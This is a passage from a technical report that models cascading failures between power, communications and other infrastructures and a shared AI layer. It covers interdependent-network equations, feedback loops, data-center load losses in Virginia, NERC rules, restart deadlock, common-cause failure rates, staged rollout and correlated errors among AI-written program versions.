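A spreadsheet can solve the equations by starting from A = B = 1 and repeatedly substituting the results into the right-hand sides until they stop changing. With q = s = 0.8, four infrastructures and k = 5, the failure of 35% of the AI sites leaves 50% of the AI layer and 59% of each infrastructure working. The threshold is 0.60, which corresponds to the loss of 40% of the AI sites. Just above it, 33% of the AI layer and 43% of each infrastructure still work, and below it nothing does. Making a fifth of the nodes independent raises the tolerable loss from 24% to 40% of the AI sites,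 but the collapse is still abrupt.

The next table gives the AI layer's threshold as infrastructures join.

| Reliance (q = s) | 1 infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 4 | Type of transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | continuous |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 | abrupt |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 | abrupt |

In every row the center weakens as more networks join. Dong, Tian and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness of Network of Networks with Interdependent and Interconnected links*, found the same for a star in which q and s are equal and only the central network is initially damaged. Their model also allows connectivity links between networks, so a node cut off within its own network can stay connected through a neighboring one. These links made the system more robust. Without them, the model reduces to the star used here. The targeted-attack paper also reports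 that the center weakens as networks are added, in a model where all the networks are initially damaged.

At q = s = 0.5 the effect is small, and four infrastructures raise the threshold only from 0.20 to 0.25. The transition is also smooth, with the AI layer shrinking gradually to nothing while about 45% of each infrastructure keeps working without it. Both papers by Dong and colleagues describe a critical reliance that separates smooth decline from abrupt collapse. In the star equations with k = 5, this critical value is about q = s = 0.69 with one infrastructure and 0.60 with four. Adding a sector could therefore make a system prone to abrupt collapse even if the existing sectors' reliance stayed the same.

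The direction of the dependence matters more than its total. Suppose there are still four infrastructures and k = 5. If the infrastructures rely fully on the AI layer and half of the AI sites need each of them (q = 1, s = 0.5), everything collapses abruptly at p = 0.65. If half of each infrastructure relies on the AI layer and every AI site needs all four infrastructures (q = 0.5, s = 1), the AI layer declines smoothly and vanishes only at p = 0.32, because enough of each infrastructure works without the AI layer to keep supporting most of the surviving AI sites. Data centers will always need electricity, so q is the quantity operators can change.

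### A hub that needs nothing back

For finance and logistics, where s is close to 0 over a day, the star equations come apart. The first becomes A = p(1 − e^(−kA)), the formula for a lone network, and the second becomes

B = (1 − e^(−kB)) · (1 − q + qA).

The AI layer now fragments only once. Each infrastructure loses the nodes whose AI partners are gone, its own network breaks up somewhat further, and the process ends in the second round. The threshold also no longer depends on the number of infrastructures. A fifth one would add to the total harm but would not make any of the others more likely to fail.

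If the hub disappears completely, A = 0 and the infrastructure behaves like a lone network that has lost a random fraction q of its nodes. It keeps a giant component only if the remaining nodes have more than one link each on average:

k(1 − q) > 1.

This condition is derived here from the star equations. *Percolation of a general network of networks* gives a continuous threshold of 1/(k(1 − q)^m) for a network that depends on m others. Setting m = 1 and the threshold to 1 gives the same limit. The following values, also derived here, are for k = 5 and total loss of the AI layer.

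| q | Links left per node, k(1 − q) | Share of the infrastructure still working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 99% |
| 0.13 | 4.35 | 86% |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 45% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 9% |
| 0.80 or more | 1.00 or less | 0% |

The high case for the grid of 1,000 substations in the previous section is q = 0.13. That grid would lose 13% of its substations directly and roughly one more percentage point through fragmentation. At q = 0.5 the indirect loss is about five points. It then grows quickly, and at q = 0.75 more than half of the nodes that could have run without AI are stranded in fragments. The limit depends on k, and is q = 0.67 for a network with three links per node and q = 0.5 for one with two.

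A partial failure of the hub does much less harm under one-way dependence than under mutual dependence. Losing 55% of the AI nodes destroyed the fully dependent pair in the first section. Under one-way dependence with q = 0.5, the same loss leaves 38% of the AI layer and 67% of the infrastructure.

The one-way estimate could be too optimistic for two reasons. All the infrastructures are hit at the same time, so they compete for the same repair crews and emergency staff. The star network also has no dependency links between infrastructures, though a real clearing site needs electricity. If the AI layer and the grid failed together, and a fraction q of the clearing sites depended on each, chosen independently, the condition would become k(1 − q)² > 1. For k = 5, the limit on q would then fall from 0.80 to 0.55.

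### One service, thousands of sites

All of these formulas pair nodes one to one, either for every node or only for those that have a dependency. An AI provider, however, might run ten or twenty large sites that serve thousands of substations, terminals and exchanges. The running example assumes equal numbers of nodes in each network only because the theory does.

Researchers have criticized the assumption of one-to-one pairing for years. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) warns that the original two-network model cannot be applied directly to a power grid and its control system, the case that inspired it. *Optimal Allocation of Interconnecting Links in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) lists early attempts to relax the assumption, including models with one-way links in which each node supports a random number of others. Some papers now study the one-to-many case specifically,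 such as *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025).

*Method for Quantitative Estimation of the Risk Propagation Threshold* (2018) gives a small worked example that joins 4 power nodes to 10 control nodes. One power node supplies two control nodes, so losing it disables both at once. When the failures stop spreading, only one power node and two control nodes still function. If the shared power node were an AI site that several hundred substations depended on, losing that site would disable all of them at once.

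For a one-way hub, the average damage doesn't depend on the number of AI sites. If half the AI capacity fails, half of the dependent nodes lose support, whether the capacity was in ten sites or ten thousand. But with few sites, the damage varies much more from one event to the next. Suppose every substation needs the AI layer (q = 1), k = 5, each AI site serves an equal random share of the substations, and each site fails independently with probability one half. The one-to-one theory, which assumes a very large number of nodes, predicts that half of the substations lose support and about 45% keep working. The grid collapses completely only if no more than 20% of the substations keep their support, and the chance of that depends on the number of sites.

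| AI sites | Chance that the grid collapses completely |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 100 | less than one in a billion |

These figures, derived here, assume that each site can work without the others and that sites fail independently. The second assumption is optimistic for sites that run the same software.

Sites of unequal size bring the layer closer to the top of the table. The spread of the damage depends on the sum of the squares of the sites' shares, and one divided by that sum gives an effective number of sites. An AI layer with one site that serves half of all substations and ten that serve 5% each has eleven sites but an effective number of only 3.6. Counting data centers is therefore a bad way to judge how spread out a provider is. The modeler needs to know how many dependent nodes each site serves and whether they lie close together, because a block of neighboring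 substations does not behave like a random sample.

In practice, the modeler runs a simulation. The modeler lists the AI sites and the nodes each one serves, draws a set of failed sites, removes every node that depended on them and had no fallback, and measures the giant component of what is left. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a distribution of outcomes, and the share of runs that end in collapse replaces the single threshold. If the layer is one service under one control system, there are only two cases. Either every node has support, or none does and the infrastructure holds together only if k(1 − q) > 1.

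The mismatch is worse when the dependence is mutual. If ten AI sites each serve 100 of 1,000 substations and draw power from one of those 100, the no-feedback condition can hold for that one substation. The other 99 depend on a site that is powered by a different substation, so their failures can spread from site to site in the long chains that the feedback condition describes. Because it is shared, a hub with s above 0 violates the central assumption of the star equations, so thresholds computed from them, including the 0.76 of the running example, may be too low.

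## Closing the loop: the AI layer's own need for power and connectivity

The star equations assume the no-feedback condition, which a shared hub breaks. Researchers have also solved the case without that condition, and the predicted outcomes are much worse.

### Rings of networks and chains of nodes

The literature uses "loop" for two arrangements. The first is a ring of networks, as when the AI layer depends on communications, communications depends on power, and power depends on the AI layer. The second is the feedback condition, which concerns individual nodes. It holds when a substation can depend on an AI site that depends on a different substation, which in turn depends on a different AI site, so that the chain of dependencies runs back and forth between the two networks.

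A ring of networks and long chains of dependent nodes can each occur without the other. Three networks can form a ring in which one AI site, one exchange and one substation need only each other, so a failure there directly stops those three nodes and spreads no further along the dependency links. Two networks cannot form such a ring, but they contain long chains if each node depends on a random node in the other network.

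Suppose substation A needs AI site 1, and site 1 fails. Substation A then stops. If A powers AI site 2, site 2 stops too, and so does substation B, which needs site 2. Under the no-feedback condition, the only AI site A can power is site 1, which has already failed, so the damage ends after one site and one substation.

The length of these chains depends on q, the probability that a node needs a node in the other network. A chain continues until it reaches an autonomous node, one that needs nothing from the other network, so it has at least l links with probability q^l. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012) use this exponential decline in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* to explain why feedback matters little when q is small. At q = 0.5, only 3% of nodes have chains of five or more links. At q = 0.9, 59% do, and 12% have chains of at least 20 links.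 The average length is q/(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1.

Full dependence is the extreme case. If two networks have 1,000 nodes each, and every node needs exactly one random node in the other network and supports exactly one, the dependency links form closed circuits. The circuit through a given AI site is equally likely to contain any number of AI sites from 1 to 1,000. One failure stops its whole circuit, which on average is about half of each network. Any node that this cuts off from the rest of its own network also fails and starts another chain of failures.

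### The formulas with and without feedback

In their 2013 paper, Gao and colleagues consider a set of random networks that all have the same k. Each network depends on m others, a fraction q of its nodes needs each of those m, and the initial failure removes a fraction 1 − p of the nodes from every network. With feedback, the share P of nodes still working at the end is

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)) · (1 − q + qP)^m.

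The part before the dot is the formula for a lone network. The last bracket covers the m partner networks: in each of them, a node either needs nothing (1 − q) or needs a node that works (qP). Without feedback the formula is

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)) · w^m, where w = ½(1 − q + √((1 − q)² + 4qP)).

The square root comes from solving w = 1 − q + qP/w, which is the feedback formula with P replaced by P/w. Under the no-feedback condition, a third node in the first network cannot cause a partner to fail, so a partner is safer than an average node. Dividing P by w removes the risk of that kind of failure.

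For two fully dependent networks (m = 1, q = 1), the feedback formula becomes P = p(1 − e^(−kP))P. If P is not zero, dividing by it gives 1 = p(1 − e^(−kP)), which has no solution because the right-hand side is always below 1. The only solution is therefore P = 0, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the failure of a single node destroys both networks however large k is. Without feedback, the same pair survives moderate damage if k is above 2.4554.

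The values below are for k = 8 and three partner networks, a case that Gao and colleagues also use. The thresholds and working shares come from solving the two formulas.

| Reliance q | Threshold p_c, no feedback | Threshold p_c, feedback | Working with no initial damage, no feedback | Working with no initial damage, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 99.8% | 52% |
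| 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 99.5% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | none | 93% | 0% |

The largest survivable q is 0.546 without feedback and 0.5 with it. These limits are close, but the two systems differ by much more than the limits show. At q = 0.4, which is below its limit, the system with feedback loses almost half of its nodes before anyone attacks it. About 0.03% of the nodes in a random network with k = 8 have no links, and these are enough to start the cascade.

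The sudden change between q = 0.3 and q = 0.4 occurs because, with feedback, a failed node stops on average q nodes in each of the m partner networks, or mq in total. If mq is greater than 1, each round of failures is larger than the last, and for m = 3 this happens above q = 1/3. Without feedback, a failure causes no new failures in the network it came from, so it spreads to (m − 1)q others, and growth begins at q = 1/2. Gao and colleagues derive the same limit, 1/(m − 1), for networks with very unequal link counts in which every node has at least two links.

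### Same threshold, smaller surviving part

In the first two rows the thresholds are identical, and both formulas equal 1/(k(1 − q)^m). Just above the threshold, almost no nodes work in any network, so a node that depends on a partner almost certainly depends on a failed one, however long its chain of dependencies. The last connected piece consists almost entirely of nodes that depend on no other, which are a fraction (1 − q)^m of all nodes, and it breaks up when they average fewer than one link each. The length of the chains matters at higher p, where many partners still work and each additional failure can spread along a chain. With q = 0.4 and an initial loss of 10% in every network, 59% of the nodes work without feedback and 32% with it.

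The agreement between the thresholds depends on the networks all dying together. In a star, the infrastructures can outlive the hub, so the partners of the last AI sites are mostly alive and it matters what those partners need. Bashan and colleagues give the star equations with feedback. For initial damage to the AI layer alone and separate values of q and s, they become

A = p(1 − e^(−kA)) · (1 − s + sB)^m

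B = (1 − e^(−kB)) · (1 − q + qA).

In the running example with q = s = 0.5, feedback raises the AI layer's threshold from 0.25 to 0.73. Even with no initial damage, only 61% of the AI layer works, compared with 98% without feedback. At q = s = 0.8, where the threshold without feedback was 0.60, nothing works. Feedback has a larger effect than any other change considered so far, including a change in the number of infrastructures.

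Dong, Tian and colleagues (2013), in *Percolation on interacting networks with feedback-dependency links*, reach the same conclusion for two networks that also share ordinary connectivity links. Feedback raises the threshold and causes abrupt collapse to begin at a lower reliance. Gao and colleagues conclude instead that random networks with feedback always decline smoothly. But solving their formula for two networks with k = 5 gives a small jump once q passes 0.71, so a modeler should not rely on a gradual warning. Gao and colleagues' limit on q with feedback, 1 − (1/k)^(1/m), also assumes a smooth decline and is too low where the jump occurs.

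### Why the number of networks drops out

Neither formula contains the number of networks, n. If every network has the same k, q and number of partners, m, they end up with the same working share, so one equation describes them all. Whether a node works depends on its m partners, and the probability that each partner works is already in that equation. Gao and colleagues tested this on six networks with two partners each and twelve networks with three each, using 200,000 nodes per network, and both sets of simulations matched the formula.

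A ring shows the reason more directly. Suppose half of each network's nodes need the next network in the ring, and each network loses 1% of its nodes at the start. Each then loses another 0.5% because of damage in the next network, 0.25% because of damage two networks away, and so on, for a total of 2%. The total is the same whether the ring has three networks or thirty. *Resilience of Networks Formed of Interdependent Modular Networks* (Shekhtman, Shai and Havlin, 2018) also finds that the number of networks has no effect in a ring of this kind, and that the collapse is abrupt for some values of k and q.

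This result holds only if every network is damaged at the start. If only the AI layer loses nodes, the damage travels around the ring and returns multiplied by q³ in a ring of three and by q³⁰ in a ring of thirty, so a short ring is more dangerous than a long one. The result also fails for a star, because the hub has four partners and each infrastructure has one. Adding an infrastructure gives the hub another partner, which in effect raises m.

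### A quick estimate for the AI layer and the grid

For small damage, one can estimate the effect of the loop without solving any equation. Suppose a fraction d of the AI sites fails. The grid loses a fraction qd of its substations. Those substations supplied power to AI sites, so the AI layer loses a further qsd, which costs the grid q²sd, and so on. The AI layer's total loss is

d(1 + qs + (qs)² + …) = d/(1 − qs),

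and the grid loses q times as much. Once the data centers' backup power runs out, s is close to 1. With s = 1, q = 0.5 doubles the initial loss and q = 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The high case for the grid of 1,000 substations, q = 0.13, adds only 15%.

The next table compares the estimate with the full equations for k = 5, s = 1 and q = 0.5. The last two columns exclude losses that also occur in an undamaged system.

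| AI sites that fail initially | Estimated total loss of AI sites | Full calculation, feedback | Full calculation, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 20.1% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 37.9% | 21.2% |

The estimate works well here only with feedback. If each AI site drew its power from the one substation that depended on it, the damage would barely grow.

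The estimate becomes unreliable when qs is close to 1. With q = 0.9 and k = 10, an initial loss of 1% becomes about 9%, close to the predicted 10%, but a loss of 5% becomes 36% instead of 50%, because a site cannot fail twice. At an initial loss of about 12%, the AI layer drops abruptly from about 28% working to zero, which the estimate does not predict. The error is worse with k = 5, because about 0.7% of the nodes in each network are isolated from the start and the loop multiplies this loss. At this k, the system collapses even without initial damage for any q above roughly 0.86. The "ten times the loss" estimate is therefore useful only for networks with many links per node.

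Several infrastructures can form a loop with the AI layer at once, and their effects add up in the denominator of d/(1 − q₁s₁ − q₂s₂ − …). If power and communications each had q = 0.4 and every AI site needed both, either loop alone would multiply the loss by about 1.7, but the two together would multiply it by 5, so studying the sectors one at a time would miss most of the amplification.

### Data centers that leave the grid

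Grid operators have recorded data centers and the grid disturbing each other. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and equipment that automatically tries to reconnect a faulted line kept re-energizing it. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, this caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. The protection equipment cleared each fault correctly within 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand still left the grid, all of it from data centers. NERC places the event only in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers the eastern half of the continent. PJM Interconnection, the regional grid operator, places it in the utility Dominion Energy's Virginia zone, where data centers are tightly clustered.

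The customers' own protection equipment, not the utility's, disconnected them by switching to batteries and generators. NERC found that many sites count voltage disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, move to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. Most of the load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. Losing demand raises frequency and voltage, so operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level.

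A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM reports that 2,970 MW of data-center load dropped off the grid first. The voltage then rose, which caused a second group of data centers, with 1,099 MW of load, to drop off. The net loss was about 3,800 MW of roughly 100,000 MW of demand, the largest such event PJM has seen. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

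The second wave is a feedback step because the first group's departure caused the second group's. It was 37% as large as the first, and PJM mentions no third wave. One event is not enough to establish a reliable ratio, but a modeler could use 37% as a first measurement of how strongly such departures spread.

However, the events do not demonstrate the loop in the star equations. In that loop, substations fail because an AI service has stopped, and no substation failed for that reason. The servers kept running on backup power, so any AI service they hosted probably never stopped. The data centers affected the grid through their electricity demand, and no account gives AI's share of that demand. The events do show that a transmission fault reaches many data centers within seconds and that their combined response affects the grid. A model needs a separate term for this effect, because it would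 exist even with q = 0.

In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes that the settings made sense for each site individually, but the sites trip together because operators reused the same reference designs on one campus after another. He also cites NERC's count of two data-center load losses above 1,000 MW in 2025.

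### What NERC has done since

NERC set up a Large Loads Task Force in August 2024, a month after the first Virginia event. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) lists the incident review, two workshops and a report on the risks of emerging loads among its output for 2025. In January 2026, NERC (2026) announced a second review, on cryptocurrency-mining sites that cut their demand during ordinary voltage dips. NERC issued the Level 3 alert on May 4, with answers due by August 3. According to Savalia, the alert asks grid planners to collect the settings of data centers' backup systems, when and at what voltage sites reconnect, and how fast their demand ramps up and down.

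Binding rules are now close. On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets and reliability, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computational loads by December 31 (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft passed its final ballot in October. It would apply to loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

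The first set of NERC standards leaves out the requirement that matters most here, a minimum standard for staying connected during a disturbance (ride-through). PJM expects that standard only in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM (2026) filed its own proposal on November 16, which aims to keep data centers connected during transmission disturbances.

If the rules work, they will weaken the effect transmitted through electricity demand. They will not change q or s, because a data center that rides through a short dip still needs power in a long blackout. The rules help modelers mainly by providing each site's connection point, settings and reconnection time, which let them replace a randomly assigned dependency link with the actual one.

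### Dependence on communications

Besides the connection its customers use, a data center often relies on remote services, such as the system that checks users' identities or the one that tells each server which version of a program to run. If one of these is unreachable, a site can be useless even with power and working servers. This dependency is easy to miss in an inventory because the carrier's contract covers the cable but not the remote services.

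Operators usually buy connections from more than one carrier, so a site can lose one and stay online. If 10% of the communications nodes fail, a site that relies on one connection has a 10% chance of losing service, and a site with two independent connections has a 1% chance. With two connections, the return path contributes s times the square of the loss. This is negligible when damage is small, so the quick estimate can leave out communications. Gao and colleagues (2013) account for such redundancy with a version of their equations in which a node fails only if all its supporting nodes fail.

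The benefit depends on the carriers being independent. Two carriers may lease fiber in the same trench or power their equipment from the same substation. If half of a provider's sites have such a shared dependency, then s for communications is about 0.5, however many carrier contracts the provider has signed for each site.

Communications and power also depend on each other, with or without AI. Telephone exchanges need electricity, and grid operators use communication lines to send switching commands and receive readings. The AI layer joins this loop as a third member, so an estimate that counts only the AI layer's direct links to each infrastructure leaves out the damage that passes from one infrastructure to another.

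### Restarting after a collapse

The equations so far describe a system that starts out healthy and loses nodes. A system that has shut down completely may be unable to restart because its parts depend on each other. Suppose operators need the AI service to plan which power lines to switch back on, but the AI sites have no electricity until those lines are on. Once the backup power runs out, neither the grid nor the AI service can restart. This restart deadlock can persist even after every broken component has been repaired.

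Solving the same equations from A = B = 0 instead of 1 shows when the system can restart after a complete shutdown. At first, only the fraction 1 − q of substations that need no AI can run. They form a connected grid if k(1 − q) > 1, and that grid must then power enough AI sites to connect with one another. With k = 5, s = 1 and feedback, this succeeds only for q below about 0.68, but a system that is already running stays up for q below about 0.86. Between these values, the system has two possible states. At q = 0.8, for example, about 90% of the AI sites and the substations work in normal operation, but after a complete shutdown none of them comes back without outside help.

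An operator could therefore see almost no change in daily performance as q rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over several years, because the lost ability to restart shows only after a total failure. Outage statistics cannot reveal the loss either, since partial outages don't require a full restart. These values hold only if connections are random and AI sites need one another. The AI layer restarts more easily if each site can work alone.

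Power grids have a version of this problem. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so grid operators keep some plants that can start without it and plan the order in which to restore the rest. Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when a command issued during maintenance cut the links between its data centers. The outage also disabled the internal tools that engineers would normally have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the sites.

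The remedy in both cases is a recovery path that uses neither of the services being restored. For a grid with a shared AI layer, the restoration plan, switching procedures and contact lists must work with the AI service off, and someone must practice them that way. This drill has to begin from a simulated blackout, whereas the switch-off test used to measure q can use a healthy grid.

Reconnecting the data centers also needs a plan. NERC warns that large blocks of load reconnecting without control create voltage and balancing problems of their own. After a blackout, the AI sites would be among the largest customers waiting for power, and a grid with few plants running could reconnect them only in small steps. Operators who need the AI service to manage the rest of the restoration would want to reconnect those sites first, but smaller loads would be easier for a weak grid to supply.

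## Setting the initial damage when all AI instances are copies

The calculations so far, like those of Gao and colleagues, begin by removing a random fraction 1 − p of the nodes. This step usually assumes that each node fails independently with a small probability. That assumption suits substations hit by falling trees but not an AI layer, because its instances (the running copies of the model, each counted here as one node) share trained parameters, software and often a login system. A fault in anything they share is present in all of them at once.

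The formulas do not actually need the nodes to fail independently. They work for any number of failed nodes, as long as the failed ones are a random sample of the network. A modeler can therefore keep the thresholds and replace p with a random quantity D, the fraction of the AI layer that fails in one event. Then

P(collapse) = P(D > 1 − p_c).

In the running example 1 − p_c is about 0.24. The average of D says little about this probability.

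### The same average with very different risks

Suppose the AI layer has 1,000 instances and each is out of service 1% of the time. If they fail independently, about 10 are typically down at any moment, and almost never more than 30. Collapse in the running example requires 236 instances to be down at once, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Reliability engineers have a simple correction for failures with a shared cause, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. K. N. Fleming introduced this beta-factor model in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of each unit into two parts:

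λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The first part covers failures of one instance alone, and the second covers failures that hit every instance together. With β = 0.1, a tenth of each instance's failures are shared. If shared failures take as long to repair as the others, each instance is still down about 1% of the time, but the whole layer is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year.

| How the instances fail | Each instance is down | More than 24% of the layer is down |
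|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% of the time | practically never |
| β = 0.01 | 1% | 53 minutes a year |
| β = 0.1 | 1% | 8.8 hours a year |
| β = 0.3 | 1% | 26 hours a year |
| β = 1 | 1% | 88 hours a year |

Every row is consistent with 99% availability per instance, so if a provider publishes only this figure, its customers cannot judge the risk of collapse.

Choosing β is the hard part. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist that gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that process safety signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. An older checklist by Humphreys (1987) reaches 30% for a system with the worst rating on all eight factors, but similarity accounts for only 3.5 percentage points of that. Experts set these scores for industrial equipment, where even two identical sensors age and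 clog separately. Software does not wear out, and a bug that crashes one copy will crash any identical copy that meets the same condition, so β = 0.1 may well be too low for an AI layer.

A provider could estimate β from its incident log by dividing the instance-hours lost in layer-wide events by all instance-hours lost. These events are rare, so a few years without one would make the estimate low even if the danger remained.

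### Shared causes that hit part of the layer

The binomial failure rate model allows for the many shared causes that stop only some units, whereas the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause stops them all. Shocks arrive at random, and each shock stops each unit with probability u. Rausand and Lundteigen work through a group of three units, any one of which can do the job alone, with a yearly test that finds any hidden failures. Each unit fails by itself 5 times per million hours. Shocks come 10 times per million hours and stop a given unit with probability 0.2, which adds 2 failures per million hours. All three units fail together in only 0.8% of shocks. Yet shocks account for about 94% of the time that the group is unavailable, because three separate failures between tests are even rarer than a shock that stops all three units.

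With 1,000 instances instead of three, chance within each shock averages out, so D is almost equal to u. A shock with u = 0.20 takes out about 200 instances, with a standard deviation of about 13, and exceeds the limit of the running example about 0.3% of the time. A shock with u = 0.30 almost always exceeds it. The modeler can therefore consider only how often shocks of each severity occur, rather than what happens to single instances.

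That rate is difficult to measure because it includes shocks that caused no failures. A bad configuration file that engineers caught before release is one such shock, and few companies count those. The modeler must also avoid counting damage twice. Rausand and Lundteigen quote one definition of common cause failures that includes only "first-in-line" failures and excludes the results of a cascade. If an AI site stops because its substation stopped, and the substation stopped because the AI layer failed, the loss belongs in the cascade equations and not in D, which should contain only first-in-line losses.

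### What the copies share, and what staged rollout can limit

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several units to the root cause. A typing error in a configuration file is a root cause, and the system that sends the file to every instance within minutes is the coupling factor. Their examples of coupling factors include shared software, procedures, operating staff and location. The instances in an AI layer run by one company may well share the first three.

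Staged rollout weakens the coupling that comes from updating all instances at once. The operator sends a change to perhaps 1% of the instances, watches for errors, then extends it to 5%, 20% and finally all of them, reversing it if something goes wrong.

| Shared cause | How it stops many instances | Can staged rollout limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Every copy makes the same error on the same kind of input | Yes for new weights, if the fault shows during the trial; no for a fault already in use |
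| Software update | New code crashes or slows each server that installs it | Yes, if the fault shows early |
| Configuration | A wrong limit or routing rule blocks requests | Only if configuration changes go through the same stages as code |
| Authentication | Working instances reject every user | Only for changes to the login system; not if the single service goes down or a certificate expires |
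| Order to withdraw the model | The provider or a government has it switched off everywhere | No; but the order could set a date and leave time to switch |

The configuration row is the easiest for companies to get wrong, because a settings file looks less risky than new code. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows computers, was a data file that skipped the staged release the company used for its program.

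The threshold helps set the size of the rollout stages. In the running example, the share of instances with the new version must stay below 24% until the last check. A lower limit would be safer, because a failure of 20% of the AI sites leaves only 67% of each infrastructure working. A failure of 5% leaves 90%, compared with 96% in the undamaged system, so most bad updates should be detected by the time 5% of instances have the new version.

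Some bad updates will get through a staged rollout. Suppose two short stages each catch 90% of the bad updates whose faults can appear during a stage. If the catches were independent, 1% of those updates would get through both. But a fault triggered only by a certain date or an unusual input will escape both stages if the trigger doesn't occur in either. If a fifth of all bad updates have faults of this kind, at least a fifth will reach every instance, however many short stages the operator adds. Longer waits between stages help, but they delay security fixes.

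### From causes to a yearly probability

A modeler can now list the events, give each a yearly rate r and a damage D, and add up the rates of those whose damage exceeds the limit. If R is this sum and events arrive at random, the chance of at least one collapse in a year is 1 − e^(−R). The rates in the next table are invented to show the method.

| Event | Rate per year | D | Above 24%? | Above 40%? |
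|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site loses power or its connection | 6 | 2% | no | no |
| Bad update stopped at an early stage | 3 | 5% | no | no |
| Configuration error that reaches a third of the instances | 0.5 | 33% | yes | no |
| Bad update or configuration that reaches all instances | 0.3 | 100% | yes | yes |
| Failure of the login system | 0.2 | 100% | yes | yes |
| Order to withdraw the model | 0.05 | 100% | yes | yes |

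The sum for the running example is R = 1.05, which gives a 65% chance of collapse in a year. Without staged rollout, the three updates in the second row would have reached all the instances, raising R to 4.05 and the chance to 98%. If operators reduce reliance to q = s = 0.8, where the limit is 40%, one row drops out of the sum and the chance falls to 42%. If the instances failed independently, collapse would already be practically impossible, and reducing reliance would only make it less likely.

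The remaining rows have D = 100%, and no threshold below 1 protects against these events. For them, the modeler should return to the condition for losing the hub completely, k(1 − q) > 1, instead of using p_c. So if copies fail together, q matters far more than the exact threshold of the star.

### Would different models fail separately?

One remedy is to replace some of the copies with a different model. Software engineers tried the equivalent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions failed independently and each was wrong on one input in 10,000, at least two would be wrong together on about 3 inputs in 100 million.

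*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of one million tests. In that trial, six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

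About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute the faults they describe to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and do not think the specification caused the shared faults. They also warn that the result comes from one small program and does not show that N-version programming fails to work. Defenders of N-version programming still criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

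*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding tools running 23 models wrote the same program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty versions got the same two of the fifteen launch conditions wrong, often because they computed the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle enclosing them.

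Voting still helped. A group of three versions failed on 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for a single version. About 68% of the possible groups never failed, but some failed on as many as 419 tests because two of their members had made the same mistake. An operator cannot tell in advance which kind of group it has picked.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure was 24%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. The comparison treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the measured overlap in failures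 comes from hard tests that almost any program would fail. Those shared failures still matter to anyone relying on a vote, because hard cases are where the vote is needed.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

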